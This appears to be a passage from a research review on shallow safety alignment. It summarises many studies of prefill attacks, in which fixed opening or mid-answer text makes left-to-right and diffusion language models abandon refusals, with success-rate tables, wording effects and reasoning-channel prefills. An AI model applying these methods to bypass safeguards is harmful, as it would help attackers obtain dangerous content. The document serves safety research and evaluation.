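| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 1.0% to 14.1%, depending on the phrase |

The base models could already continue a refusal, so training only had to make the opening words likely. The trained models rely on a few stock openings. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the benchmark with one of two phrases.

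### Why the change stays near the start

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to gaps in the training data. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers written by people, who are unlikely to write a harmful opening and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes it for continuing one.

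Lyu and colleagues add another explanation, which is that the training signal weakens after the opening of a refusal. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to one minus that token's probability. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99. If it then gives each later token a probability near 0.99, the push on those tokens is only about 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove that in this limiting case, both supervised fine-tuning and DPO leave later predictions close to the base model's. When they measured two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose only to around 0.5 after the opening, so the later signal is weaker than at the start but far from zero.

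Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives a stricter result for reinforcement learning. The training signal at each position depends on how much the choice of token there changes the expected harm of the finished answer. If every answer that opens with an apology ends up harmless and every answer that opens compliantly ends up harmful, the thirtieth token makes no difference to the harm, so the signal there is exactly zero. Young concludes that standard methods cannot produce deep alignment, even with more data or better optimisation, and that harmful openings must be supplied separately during training.

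This conclusion overstates what happens in practice. The training signal for later tokens is zero only if the opening fully determines whether the answer is harmful. A network also uses the same weights at every position, so a change made for the first tokens can carry over to later ones. Young counts DPO among the methods covered, but the proof averages over answers that the model itself generates, while DPO normally uses pairs collected beforehand. A harmful rejected answer in those pairs contains harmful text throughout.

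*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) provides evidence that DPO does change a model's predictions for later tokens. It measures suppression, the logarithm of how many times less likely training makes each token of a harmful answer. Across three models, average suppression at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after a version that ordered the training in stages. If these are natural logarithms, the averages correspond to tokens about 27 and 8,100 times less likely.

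Models that reason before answering can show other patterns of divergence. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained a reasoning model for safety and found that its divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the answer on safety data but low on general data. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess each request and record a decision before answering. Its divergence from the untrained version was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and then gradually vanished. If an attacker could fix the assessment and the decision as well, the model might therefore still behave much like the untrained one. These cases show that shallow alignment, though common after standard training, is avoidable in left-to-right models.

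### The same pattern in diffusion models

A diffusion model can fill in its answer in any order, so measuring by position is not enough, and Jeung and colleagues adapted the method to denoising steps. They had LLaDA's base model write harmful answers to 150 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, then revealed each answer one token at a time. Before revealing each token, they compared the base model's predictions for that position with those of a trained model, either LLaDA-8B-Instruct or LLaDA-1.5. Both models received the same request and the same tokens revealed so far.

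They repeated this in three orders: left to right, most confident position first, and random. In each order, and for both trained models, the divergence was high in the earliest steps and then faded quickly. The random order is the most informative because its first tokens are scattered over the whole answer. The fading there follows the number of harmful tokens already visible, which an attacker controls, and cannot come from moving towards the end of the text.

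The divergence would fade somewhat even without shallow alignment, because as more of an answer becomes visible, the remaining words become easier to guess and any two competent models will tend to agree on them. But training can prevent a collapse. In the same test, a version of LLaDA-1.5 that Jeung and colleagues had trained to stop at harmful text stayed far from the base model as generation went on.

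Wang and colleagues found that during ordinary generation in LLaDA and Dream, two typical refusal words most often became the model's top prediction within the first 8% of denoising steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions. They call this dependence on early steps "shallow-step alignment". They also found that text fixed before the first step affects safety even when it appears later in the answer.

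They also tested how long this early period lasts by committing a refusal word, at one chosen step, wherever the model already ranked it first. Doing this in the earliest steps made answers from the base versions of LLaDA and Dream safer, but after about step 8 attack success moved back towards its usual level. The test may understate the effect of a late refusal word, because it changed nothing when the model didn't rank a refusal word first at any position, which probably happens more often once much of the answer is in place.

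## Forcing the opening of a left-to-right model's answer

The simplest test of whether a refusal survives fixed text is a prefill attack. The attacker sends a harmful request x and fixes the first k tokens of the answer, ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, usually as words of agreement or the start of the requested content. The model then samples its own first token from

p(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

instead of p(y₁ | x). The attacker has thus skipped the first few factors, which safety training changes most.

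### From priming attacks to a routine test

Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) called the method priming in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*. They sent 485 AdvBench requests to two families of chat models under three conditions: with no fixed opening, with a fixed sentence of agreement that repeated the request, and with that sentence followed by a few words that began the requested content and broke off mid-sentence.

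One of the researchers read Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers and judged 0.4%, 35% and 91% of them harmful in the three conditions. The classifier Llama Guard judged only 66% harmful in the third condition. Vega and colleagues believe the classifier relied too much on apologetic phrases in answers that also contained harmful content. For Vicuna-7B, Llama Guard judged 85% of the answers harmful after the sentence of agreement alone, and the extra words barely raised that rate. Some of the answers that complied were very general or even wrong, so they were not necessarily useful to an attacker.

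Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, extended the attack to commercial models and had a second model rewrite the prefill after each failure. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, tried three simple prefills per request. At least one succeeded on 22% of requests for Gemma-7B, 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and 99% for Qwen3-8B, up to 38 percentage points more than with one standard prefill. By November 2026 the attack had become a routine test for new defences. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defence for open-weight models, includes it among five evaluation attacks and uses different openings for training and testing.

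### Fifty open-weight models and 115 prefills per request

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, published the largest test up to that time. They covered 50 open-weight models, including some base models, from six developers. They used the 179 requests in ClearHarm, which focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They devised or collected 23 kinds of prefill, from plain agreement to scrambled text, and made five variants of each, for a total of 115 prefills per request. A publicly available model with its refusals removed wrote most of them.

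Two judge models rated each output. GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored how much the output would help someone carry out the harmful request, and a score of at least 4 out of 5 counted as a successful attack. Qwen3Guard gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the output was harmful. The main results count an attack as successful only if both judges did. Neither judge saw the prefill, so the attacker's own words could not make an output look harmful.

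Let S(r, a, v) equal 1 if variant v of prefill kind a succeeds on request r, and 0 otherwise. The study reports two success rates:

best-kind rate = max over a of (1/179) · Σ_r max over v of S(r, a, v)

any-prefill rate = (1/179) · Σ_r max over a and v of S(r, a, v)

For the best-kind rate, the attacker uses the same kind of prefill on every request and has five tries at each. For the any-prefill rate, one success in 115 tries at a request is enough. As a baseline, Struppek and colleagues sent each request 115 times without a prefill. They split these attempts into 23 groups of five and compared the most successful group with the best kind of prefill.

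The table gives the results for six large, then-recent models. They include Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking, Z.ai's GLM-4.7, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek's reasoning model.

| Model | Best group of five, no prefill | Best kind of prefill | Any of 115 tries, no prefill | Any of 115 prefills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 54% | 96% | 83% | 99% |
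| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8% | 92% | 9% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | 15% | 91% | 30% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 6% | 87% | 7% | 97% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 74% | 16% | 96% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 1% | 32% | 1% | 75% |

The study's text puts the best-kind rate for Qwen3-Next Instruct above 90%, but its detailed results give 87.2%.

### What many tries inflate

The any-prefill rate describes a persistent attacker and says little about how often a single prefill works. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

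1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2%, the chance that at least one try succeeds is about 10% for five tries and 90% for 115. A model that resists 98% of prefills could therefore still have an any-prefill rate of 90%. Real tries are not independent, because some requests are much easier than others, but more tries still raise the rate. An attacker who collects 115 outputs also has to work out which one is useful, and that may be difficult for someone who needed the model's help.

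Judging errors accumulate in the same way. If the two judges together wrongly flagged 1% of harmless outputs at random, 115 harmless outputs would have a 69% chance of including at least one false success.

The baseline helps with both problems because it gives the model and the judges as many chances as the attack does. Over 115 tries without a prefill, only one of the 179 requests counted as a success against Qwen3-Next Thinking, so the judges rarely both mistake that model's ordinary refusals for harmful answers. They may make more mistakes on the odder text that follows a prefill. Struppek and colleagues checked some outputs by hand and found a few errors in each direction, which did not appear to change the overall pattern.

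Some models often gave harmful outputs even in the baseline, which had no prefill. DeepSeek-R1-0528 did so at least once for 83% of requests, and prefills added only 16 points. They made a larger difference with five tries, raising the rate from 54% to 96%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prefills raised the rate over 115 tries only from 93% to 98%. By contrast, the largest Qwen3-2507 Instruct model went from under 1% to 97%, so nearly all of its failures came from the prefills.

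The baseline rate of harmful outputs also depends on the requests. On StrongREJECT, DeepSeek-R1-0528 gave harmful outputs for 22% of requests without a prefill, compared with 83% on ClearHarm. With prefills it reached 90% there.

### Which openings work, and whether size helps

The attack's success rate depended heavily on the wording of the prefill. Averaged over the six models in the table, a generic phrase of agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests, and agreement that named the topic succeeded on 47.1%. The three most effective kinds of prefill averaged between 67% and 74%. Prefills that reversed words or broke them up with punctuation did poorly. A developer who tests a model only with a generic phrase of agreement could therefore greatly underestimate how vulnerable it is to prefilling.

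Larger models did not resist prefills better. With all 115 prefills available, the rate was 97% for both the 1-billion-parameter and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 instruction models. A difference could be hard to see in rates this close to 100%, but the rates for the best kind of prefill do not favour the larger model either, at 87% for the smaller model and 91% for the larger. Without prefills, the larger model refused more, with a rate over 115 tries of 67%, compared with 89% for the smaller.

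In one family, the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, the any-prefill rate even rose with size, from 70% at 4 billion parameters to 84% at 235 billion. Vega and colleagues had found the opposite in Llama-2, where the rate measured by Llama Guard fell from 66% at 7 billion parameters to 51% at 13 billion. But they compared only two models, and Struppek and colleagues' results across a much wider range of sizes give little reason to expect larger models to solve the problem.

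### What a prefill costs in answer quality

Struppek and colleagues measured how much prefills reduce quality on harmless tasks by putting prefills at the start of answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

GPT-OSS-120B normally solved 96.2% of the mathematics problems. When the researchers skipped its reasoning and prefilled the final answer, its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost every kind of prefill. On the science questions it fell by 14.8 points on average. The two Qwen3-Next models lost little or nothing on the mathematics problems with most kinds of prefill, so most of GPT-OSS's drop probably came from the missing reasoning rather than the prefilled words. Many harmful requests in the test asked more for facts than for calculation, so the attack might reduce the quality of those answers less than these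 scores suggest.

Struppek and colleagues also compared successful prefill answers with those of "abliterated" models, whose weights other people had edited to remove refusals. GPT-5.2 judged which answer was clearer, more complete and more detailed. It chose the prefill answer in 86.9% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B, but the edited model's answer in 85.8% of pairs for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

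None of these comparisons shows that the harmful answers were correct. Struppek and colleagues did not check the facts, which would have required expertise in sensitive subjects. Their requests were also mostly general questions that needed little specialist reasoning.

### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning in a separate section before its final answer. In most of their tests on such models, Struppek and colleagues placed the prefill at the start of this reasoning. The model still wrote the rest of the reasoning itself, as well as the final answer's first words, where refusal training has the strongest effect.

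The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking typically wrote the harmful content in their reasoning, then often refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successful attacks because the reasoning contained organised steps or working code, and anyone who runs an open model can read it. Someone using a service that hides the reasoning would see only the refusal. The table's rates for reasoning models would therefore be lower if only final answers counted.

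Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, scored reasoning and final answers separately on StrongREJECT. Prefills reduced the share of safe reasoning from 89% to 52% for Gemma4-8B, but the share of safe final answers only from 99% to 97%. For a Qwen3-8B model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, safe reasoning fell from 91% to 53% and safe final answers from 99% to 88%. They attribute the gap between reasoning and answers to reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer and so does little to keep the reasoning safe.

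Whether a model refuses can depend on whether it is free to begin its final answer. In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) fixed an entire piece of harmful reasoning and let three commercial models write the final answer. Each model complied with at most 1% of 100 AdvBench requests. When the researchers also fixed a short, unfinished opening for the answer, compliance rose to as much as 99% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 76% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but stayed at or below 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers suggest that a finished sentence can plausibly be followed by many continuations, including a refusal, while an unfinished sentence of agreement makes compliance far more likely, though they did not measure those probabilities.

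The reasoning itself can also protect a model, as it did with GPT-OSS-120B. When Struppek and colleagues put the prefill in that model's reasoning, at least one of the 115 prefills succeeded on 25% of requests. When they left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer, the figure was 100%. With no prefill, leaving the reasoning empty raised the success rate over 115 tries from under 1% to 30%. The same study found for GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next Thinking that prefills tailored to a particular model can weaken this protection.

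Reasoning does not make every model safer, however. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) compared how four open models responded to harmful and harmless requests with reasoning on and off, without an attacker's prefill. Turning reasoning on changed whether a model usually refused or complied for at most 30% of requests. It tended to make GPT-OSS-20B refuse more and the other three comply more, on both kinds of request. Continuing the reasoning differently after its first fifth rarely changed the outcome.

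In a similar case from the FAR.AI results, over 115 tries without a prefill, Qwen3-32B produced harmful text for 66% of requests when it reasoned and for 9% when it did not, although the 66% includes harmful text in the reasoning. What a model has learned to do while reasoning therefore seems to matter more than the extra tokens. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) reports that a model trained to draft an answer, check it and only then reply lost 3.68% of its safety performance on average under prefills. That test was mild, because the fixed text announced a safety check rather than agreeing to the request.

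### Rates on commercial APIs

Reported success rates are much lower in some tests of commercial APIs. Do's test, which mostly covers older models, was published in April 2026 by Trend Micro, a security vendor that sells a scanner that includes this attack. Prefills succeeded in 15.7% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8.3% on Claude Sonnet 4, 1.4% on GPT-4o and 0.5% on GPT-4o-mini. Each figure covers 420 attempts to obtain malicious code or the developer's hidden instructions to the model. For the two GPT models, it is unclear whether the forced text became part of the answer.

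These figures can't be compared directly with the FAR.AI rates, because Do counted every attempt separately. He also tested Qwen3-32B on Trend Micro's own servers, where 3.3% of attempts succeeded. In the FAR.AI study, the same model had a best-kind rate of 82% and an any-prefill rate of 98%. If every attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 98% with 115 attempts, but only 16% with five. The number of attempts could therefore explain much of the gap between the two studies. Different prefills, requests and judges probably explain the rest.

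Brůna and colleagues found that prefill attacks often succeeded against some 2025 and 2026 models available through commercial APIs, even though they made only one attempt per request and removed the prefill before judging the output. They left Gemini's optional safety filters off, which is the default, and sent it prefills through a compatibility interface that still accepted them.

| Model | Same opening for every request | Opening that names the request |
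|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 1% |

With the generic opening, DeepSeek V4 Flash began to comply and then stopped in another 22% of cases. DeepSeek V4 Flash was also the judge, but its ratings matched a researcher's on 92 of 100 outputs in the one condition the researcher checked.

Earlier tests found a similarly wide spread in success rates. Li and colleagues reported that a single fixed prefill succeeded 91% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo (which, by their account, still accepted prefills), 57% on DeepSeek V3, 49% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 12% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When a second model kept rewriting the prefill, the rate rose to 99.6% on DeepSeek V3 but only to 12% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

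Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted prefills used alone but was still vulnerable to other attacks. A method that disguises the harmful request succeeded 64% of the time without a prefill and 74% of the time with one.

Claude's low rates may have more than one cause. Li and colleagues noticed that Claude's answers often broke off after a few words, which suggests that a filter outside the model was stopping them. Brůna and colleagues note that Anthropic lists susceptibility to prefills among its evaluations, so training may also have improved.

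Some models can also recognise or abandon text that someone has inserted into their answers. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that argued against models' usual preferences on everyday questions, such as which kind of video game they would choose. When the text took the form of reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference in 48.6% of cases. When the text was the first 25 or so words of the answer, in 28% of cases the model kept to the inserted position even though, when asked afterwards, it said that someone else had written part of its answer. The questions were harmless so that an ordinary refusal could not be mistaken for recognition of the inserted text. The experiment therefore does not show how much this ability contributes to Claude's refusals of harmful requests.

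## One fixed phrase at the start, middle or end of a diffusion model's answer

Unlike a left-to-right model, a diffusion model takes a fixed phrase into account from the first denoising step, wherever the phrase is in the answer. Three research groups have tested how much the position matters, and their results seem to disagree. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the term "shallow-step alignment", found that a compliant phrase weakens refusal most at the start of the answer. *Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) found that the phrase weakens refusal more the later it appears. Yamabe and Sakuma found that fixing one token at a random position is sometimes enough to stop the model from refusing.

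The experiments differ in the position of the fixed text, its wording, the number of fixed tokens, and the denoising step at which those tokens enter the answer. Most of the disagreement between their results comes from changing two of these at once.

### The same phrase at five positions

Wang and colleagues tested two fixed phrases, changing only the position of each. The compliance phrase agreed to help and announced a list of steps, while the refusal phrase was a short apology that declined to help. They sent StrongREJECT requests to the base and instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA and Dream and had each model write a 128-token answer. Before the first denoising step, they fixed one of the phrases among the blanks, starting at about token 1, 16, 32, 64 or 96. They used Llama-Guard-3-8B to judge the results.

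| Model and fixed phrase | No phrase | Token 1 | Token 16 | Token 32 | Token 64 | Token 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Instruct, compliance | 1.3% | 93.9% | 71.9% | 51.1% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Dream-Instruct, compliance | 1.9% | 74.1% | 31.6% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| LLaDA base, compliance | 86.3% | 94.6% | 93.3% | 91.1% | 85.9% | 88.8% |
| Dream base, compliance | 66.5% | 93.3% | 88.2% | 84.4% | 73.8% | 70.3% |
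| LLaDA base, refusal | 86.3% | 7.7% | 16.6% | 35.1% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Dream base, refusal | 66.5% | 10.9% | 24.6% | 35.8% | 48.6% | 60.4% |

For both instruction-tuned models, the compliance phrase was less effective the later it appeared in the answer. It remained dangerous at every position on LLaDA, but had little effect on Dream from the middle of the answer onwards. Dream was adapted from a left-to-right model, which might explain why the start of its answer matters so much more than the rest.

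Odds show the size of the effect better than percentages. The phrase multiplied LLaDA's odds of giving a harmful answer by about 1,200 when it was fixed at token 1 and by about 32 at token 96. For Dream, the factors were about 146 and 3. These factors are rough because they depend on the very few harmful answers the models gave without a fixed phrase.

A late phrase also leaves less room after it. A phrase starting at token 96 leaves only 33 tokens, including the phrase itself. If the model has filled the earlier positions with a refusal, any harmful instructions have to fit into what is left, which may explain some of the decline. Lack of room cannot explain Dream's drop from 74% to 32% between tokens 1 and 16, because nearly all of the answer still comes after the phrase.

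The refusal phrase made both base models safer at every position, again with the largest effect at the start. Like the left-to-right base models that Qi and colleagues tested, they can evidently continue a refusal without any refusal training. The judge rated the fixed refusal as part of the answer, which could have made some answers look safer than they were. But Dream's base model still gave unsafe answers 60% of the time with the refusal at token 96, so the phrase alone evidently had little effect on the ratings. The instruction-tuned models gave unsafe answers less than 2% of the time with the refusal phrase at any position.

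### How a harmful answer can begin with a refusal

When the compliance phrase was fixed in the middle, LLaDA-Instruct sometimes refused and complied in the same answer. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the answer opens with a standard refusal and a statement that the request is illegal and unethical. The fixed phrase appears later, followed by a list of harmful steps.

The order in which the model fills its blanks helps to explain this. Suppose the phrase starts at token 64. In the first denoising steps, the model is often most confident about refusal words at the opening, because the request is harmful and the phrase is far away, so it commits those words. But the phrase introduces a list, so the most likely token right after it is the start of a list on the subject of the request. The refusal is also in the context, but it does not explain why a list begins at this point.

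An ordinary refusal is also short. After a sentence or two, the model can fill the remaining positions with end-of-answer markers. A phrase fixed later in the answer makes this unlikely, because it shows that the answer continues. Xie and colleagues observed the same behaviour and describe it as a conflict over coherence. In their account, the model starts with a refusal, then abandons it and returns to the harmful request so that the text fits the fixed phrase.

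Left-to-right models share this weakness, as Lyu and colleagues showed by inserting harmful tokens after a refusal. But in a diffusion model, the attacker can place the phrase before the model has written anything, without knowing how or where the refusal will end.

Automatic judges have trouble with these mixed answers. A keyword rule that finds an apology counts the whole answer as a refusal. Wang and colleagues checked their classifier against two people, who marked an answer unsafe if harmful instructions followed an initial refusal. On JailbreakBench requests under a template attack, the two people marked 14% and 12% of the answers unsafe, while the classifier marked 8%. The classifier may miss some mixed answers, which are probably more common when the fixed phrase comes late, so the reported rates for late positions may be too low. But for the true rate at token 96 to be as high as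 the rate at token 1, the classifier would have to miss more than two-thirds of the harmful answers at token 96.

### A study with the opposite trend

Xie and colleagues tested 100 AdvBench requests on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, fixing a phrase in the answer at token 1, 40, 80, 120 or 160. GPT-4.1 scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a score above 3 counted as a successful attack. Attacks succeeded more often when the phrase appeared later. With a phrase at the start, answers were short, and the model often agreed at first but soon refused. Xie and colleagues concluded that the middle of the answer matters more for safety than its first tokens.

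However, they changed the wording along with the position. They drew the phrase for token 1 at random from eight general offers of help, and the phrases for later positions from sixteen transitions to the next step of a procedure. Most of the offers contain nothing about the content of the answer, so a refusal can follow them fairly naturally. The transitions imply that the answer has already explained an earlier step, and most of them break off mid-sentence.

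Wording also mattered a lot in other tests. Struppek and colleagues found that generic agreement worked much less well than more specific openings on left-to-right models. Yamabe and Sakuma found that putting markers of a next or final step in the middle of LLaDA's answer lowered the probability of a refusal more than putting plain words of agreement there.

Wang and colleagues used a phrase that expressed agreement and introduced steps, and at token 1 it succeeded 94% of the time on the same model. Other studies also found that LLaDA is vulnerable at the start of its answer. In tests by Jeung and colleagues, forced openings succeeded 69.6% of the time. In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) found that a short compliant opening raised attack success by 76.9 percentage points. Xie and colleagues' low success rate at the start is therefore probably due to the ineffective opening phrases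 they used, and their results do not show that the first position matters less.

The answers may also have differed in length. A phrase at token 160 needs an answer longer than the 128 tokens that Wang and colleagues allowed, and a longer answer can leave more room for harmful text after a late phrase. Yamabe and Sakuma varied the answer length from 32 to 512 tokens and found that at 512, LLaDA gave more harmful answers even with no fixed phrase. They suggest that a long row of blanks works like a request for a long answer, whereas refusals are usually short.

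The judges also applied different standards. Llama Guard classifies an answer as safe or unsafe, while Xie and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to rate how much an answer would help someone cause harm in practice. A short answer that agrees to a request but adds little would score low on that scale. To check the judge, they compared GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of 100 Llama-2-7B answers with those of five people. They report 92% accuracy, a false positive rate of 12% and a false negative rate of 14%. These figures are inconsistent under the usual definitions, because error rates of 12% and 14% imply an accuracy between 86% and 88%. The check also did not cover diffusion models or answers containing fixed text.

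In both studies, a phrase fixed in the middle of the answer could stop LLaDA from refusing. Neither shows whether a well-chosen transition in the middle is more effective than a well-chosen opening. Answering that would require testing both kinds of wording at every position, with the same answer length and judge. Even then the comparison would be imperfect, because a transition to a second step makes little sense as the first words of an answer.

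### How many fixed tokens it takes

Yamabe and Sakuma tested LLaDA-Instruct by fixing up to 32 tokens of a harmful answer, scattered at random over 128 positions, rather than a phrase. For a single fixed token, they highlight a figure of 21% but also report an average of 17.3% over three runs. The two figures are compatible because the runs varied by several points.

They also counted successes with two other judges and repeated the test on 50 AdvBench requests:

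| Tokens fixed | JailbreakBench, GPT-4o | JailbreakBench, Llama Guard 3 | JailbreakBench, keyword rule | AdvBench, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 5.3% | 2% |
| 1 | 17.3% | 15.0% | 19.0% | 8% |
| 4 | 44.0% | 37.0% | 30.7% | 54% |
| 8 | 68.7% | 56.3% | 43.7% | 74% |
| 16 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 62.0% | 92% |
| 32 | 96.7% | 92.0% | 72.7% | 98% |

The rise is steep under all three judges, so the finding does not depend on GPT-4o. The effect of fixing a single token is less certain, because harmful answers on AdvBench rose from one in 50 to four in 50, a difference that chance could easily produce. LLaDA-1.5 gave results close to LLaDA's. MMaDA complied with 79.7% of the requests even when nothing was fixed, so there were few refusals to test.

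If each token had an independent 17.3% chance of breaking the refusal, four tokens would succeed 53% of the time, eight tokens 78% and 16 tokens 95%. The measured rates are somewhat lower, at 44%, 69% and 89%, as expected if some requests are harder than others. Scattered tokens thus seem to act much like separate draws, each with some chance of being a telling word, without needing to form a phrase.

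When many tokens are fixed, the judge also reads a lot of text that the model did not write, amounting to a quarter of the answer at 32 tokens. This does not seem to explain the high rates up to 16 tokens, because a version of LLaDA that Yamabe and Sakuma trained to recover from such states scored only 8.3% with 16 tokens fixed.

Fixed text can also stop a refusal without producing anything harmful. With four tokens fixed, LLaDA assigned almost no probability to stock refusal phrases, yet GPT-4o rated fewer than half of the finished answers harmful. In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for short structural markers of the kind that number the parts of an answer. With one marker, LLaDA produced only truncated fragments, while two or more reliably led to harmful content. They support this with sample outputs but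 give no success rate. Wang and colleagues reached 94% with one phrase, so this result also suggests that the wording matters as well as the number of tokens.

### When the tokens enter the answer

In ordinary generation, a diffusion model tends to write the start of its answer first, so the effect of a token's position is hard to separate from the effect of when it is written. Xie and colleagues had LLaDA write 128-token answers to 50 harmless and harmful prompts in 32 denoising steps. The average position of the newly filled tokens rose almost linearly over the steps for both kinds of prompt. They saw a similar tendency in Dream and MMaDA. If they generated the answers in blocks, as LLaDA's developers often do, that setting alone would have produced some of this order.

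Fixing a phrase at token 96 before the first step separates the effect of when text is inserted from the effect of where it appears, because the phrase is present from the start of generation but comes late in the answer. Attacks on LLaDA with a phrase at that position succeeded 30% of the time, which shows that text present from the first step can affect safety even when it doesn't open the answer.

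In *DiffuGuard*, Li and colleagues instead kept the position constant and varied the timing. They had LLaDA answer harmful requests, worded to get past refusals, in 64 denoising steps, and forced a refusal word into the first position at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. The earlier they inserted the word, the more attack success fell. Inserting it early lowered attack success by about 22.6 percentage points more than inserting it midway.

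The *DiffuGuard* test always inserted the refusal word, so it covers cases left out of the similar test by Wang and colleagues, who committed a refusal word only if the model already ranked it first at some position. By step 32, though, LLaDA had probably already filled the first position, so the forced word replaced an earlier choice and stood in front of a half-written answer that the model could no longer change.

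Refusal words committed early also usually prevail over compliant words added later. When Singh added a compliant opening without removing the refusal words the model had already committed, the attack succeeded only 5.7% of the time. In the mixed answers described above, by contrast, the compliant phrase was there before the model committed any refusal.

Yamabe and Sakuma's results seem to show the opposite, since they describe their attack as stronger the later it happens, but in their design a later attack also fixes more text. The model fills one token per step, and the intervention replaces its whole answer so far with tokens from the harmful answer. An attack at step 16 therefore fixes about 16 tokens, all from the harmful answer, and removes any refusal the model had begun. The rise from 17.3% at step 1 to 88.7% at step 16 shows the effect of fixing more text and doesn't isolate the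 effect of timing.

The experiments vary these factors as follows:

| Experiment | Position | Wording | Number of fixed tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Five positions | Same phrase | Same | Before the first step |
| Xie and colleagues | Five positions | Offers of help at the start, transitions later | A short phrase each time | Before generation |
| Yamabe and Sakuma | Random | Tokens from a harmful answer | 1 to 32 | Later as the number rises |
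| Li and colleagues | Always first | Same refusal word | One | Six different steps |

Bach and colleagues used Yamabe and Sakuma's attack to follow what happens after the intervention. At each step, for every position i that is still blank, they added up the probabilities of 36 refusal tokens, Rᵢ, and of 32 compliance tokens, Cᵢ. They then computed

G = Σ log( Rᵢ / Cᵢ ), summed over the blank positions i

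A positive G means that the model leans towards refusing. Averaged over 400 HarmBench requests, G stayed positive without intervention. It partly recovered after an intervention at step 1, but not after one at step 8. The later intervention also left more harmful tokens in place, so this comparison again doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of the number of harmful tokens. The sign of G is more informative than its size, which is hard to compare between steps because the sum has fewer terms as the blanks fill up.

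These studies also differ in decoding order. Yamabe and Sakuma describe a basic schedule that chooses at random which predictions to keep, while Bach and colleagues kept the most confident ones. Li and colleagues found that attacks using requests designed to get past refusals succeeded about 10.3 percentage points more often under the confidence rule than under a more random choice. Small differences between studies may therefore come from this setting alone.

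### The end of the answer

There is very little evidence on what happens when an attacker fixes only the final tokens. Wang and colleagues started their latest-placed phrase at token 96 of 128, which left room for more text after it. The latest position Xie and colleagues tested was token 160, and there too the phrase was a transition that needed text after it. Yamabe and Sakuma must have placed some of their random tokens near the end, but they did not report success by position.

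Text fixed at the very end can only influence what comes before it, including the opening, where refusals are strongest. Dream's 5% at token 96 suggests that such text might achieve little on that model, but the effect on LLaDA is less certain, given its 30%. A phrase that announces a list is useless with no blanks after it, so a fair test would instead fix a closing sentence that implies the answer has already given the instructions. Such a sentence would be very unlikely after a refusal, so by Bayes' rule it should be strong evidence against one. It is unknown whether LLaDA or Dream would give it that much weight from so far away.

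### Attackers who control only the prompt

All of these attacks need direct access to positions in the answer. Xie and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could get a phrase into a chosen position by changing only the prompt. They adapted greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which adds a string of tokens to the request and keeps swapping them to make a chosen output more probable. On 100 AdvBench requests, the attack succeeded 33% of the time when the target was the first token and 2% of the time when it was the thirtieth. Asking LLaDA in plain words to start a given phrase at a given point in the middle of its answer did not work.

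They attribute this to the model's tendency to write from left to right. A word right after the prompt is fairly easy to predict. To predict an exact phrase at token 30, the model would have to choose it while the 29 tokens before it are still blank. The phrases again differed between the two positions, so position may not explain the whole gap between 33% and 2%, though the gap is large.

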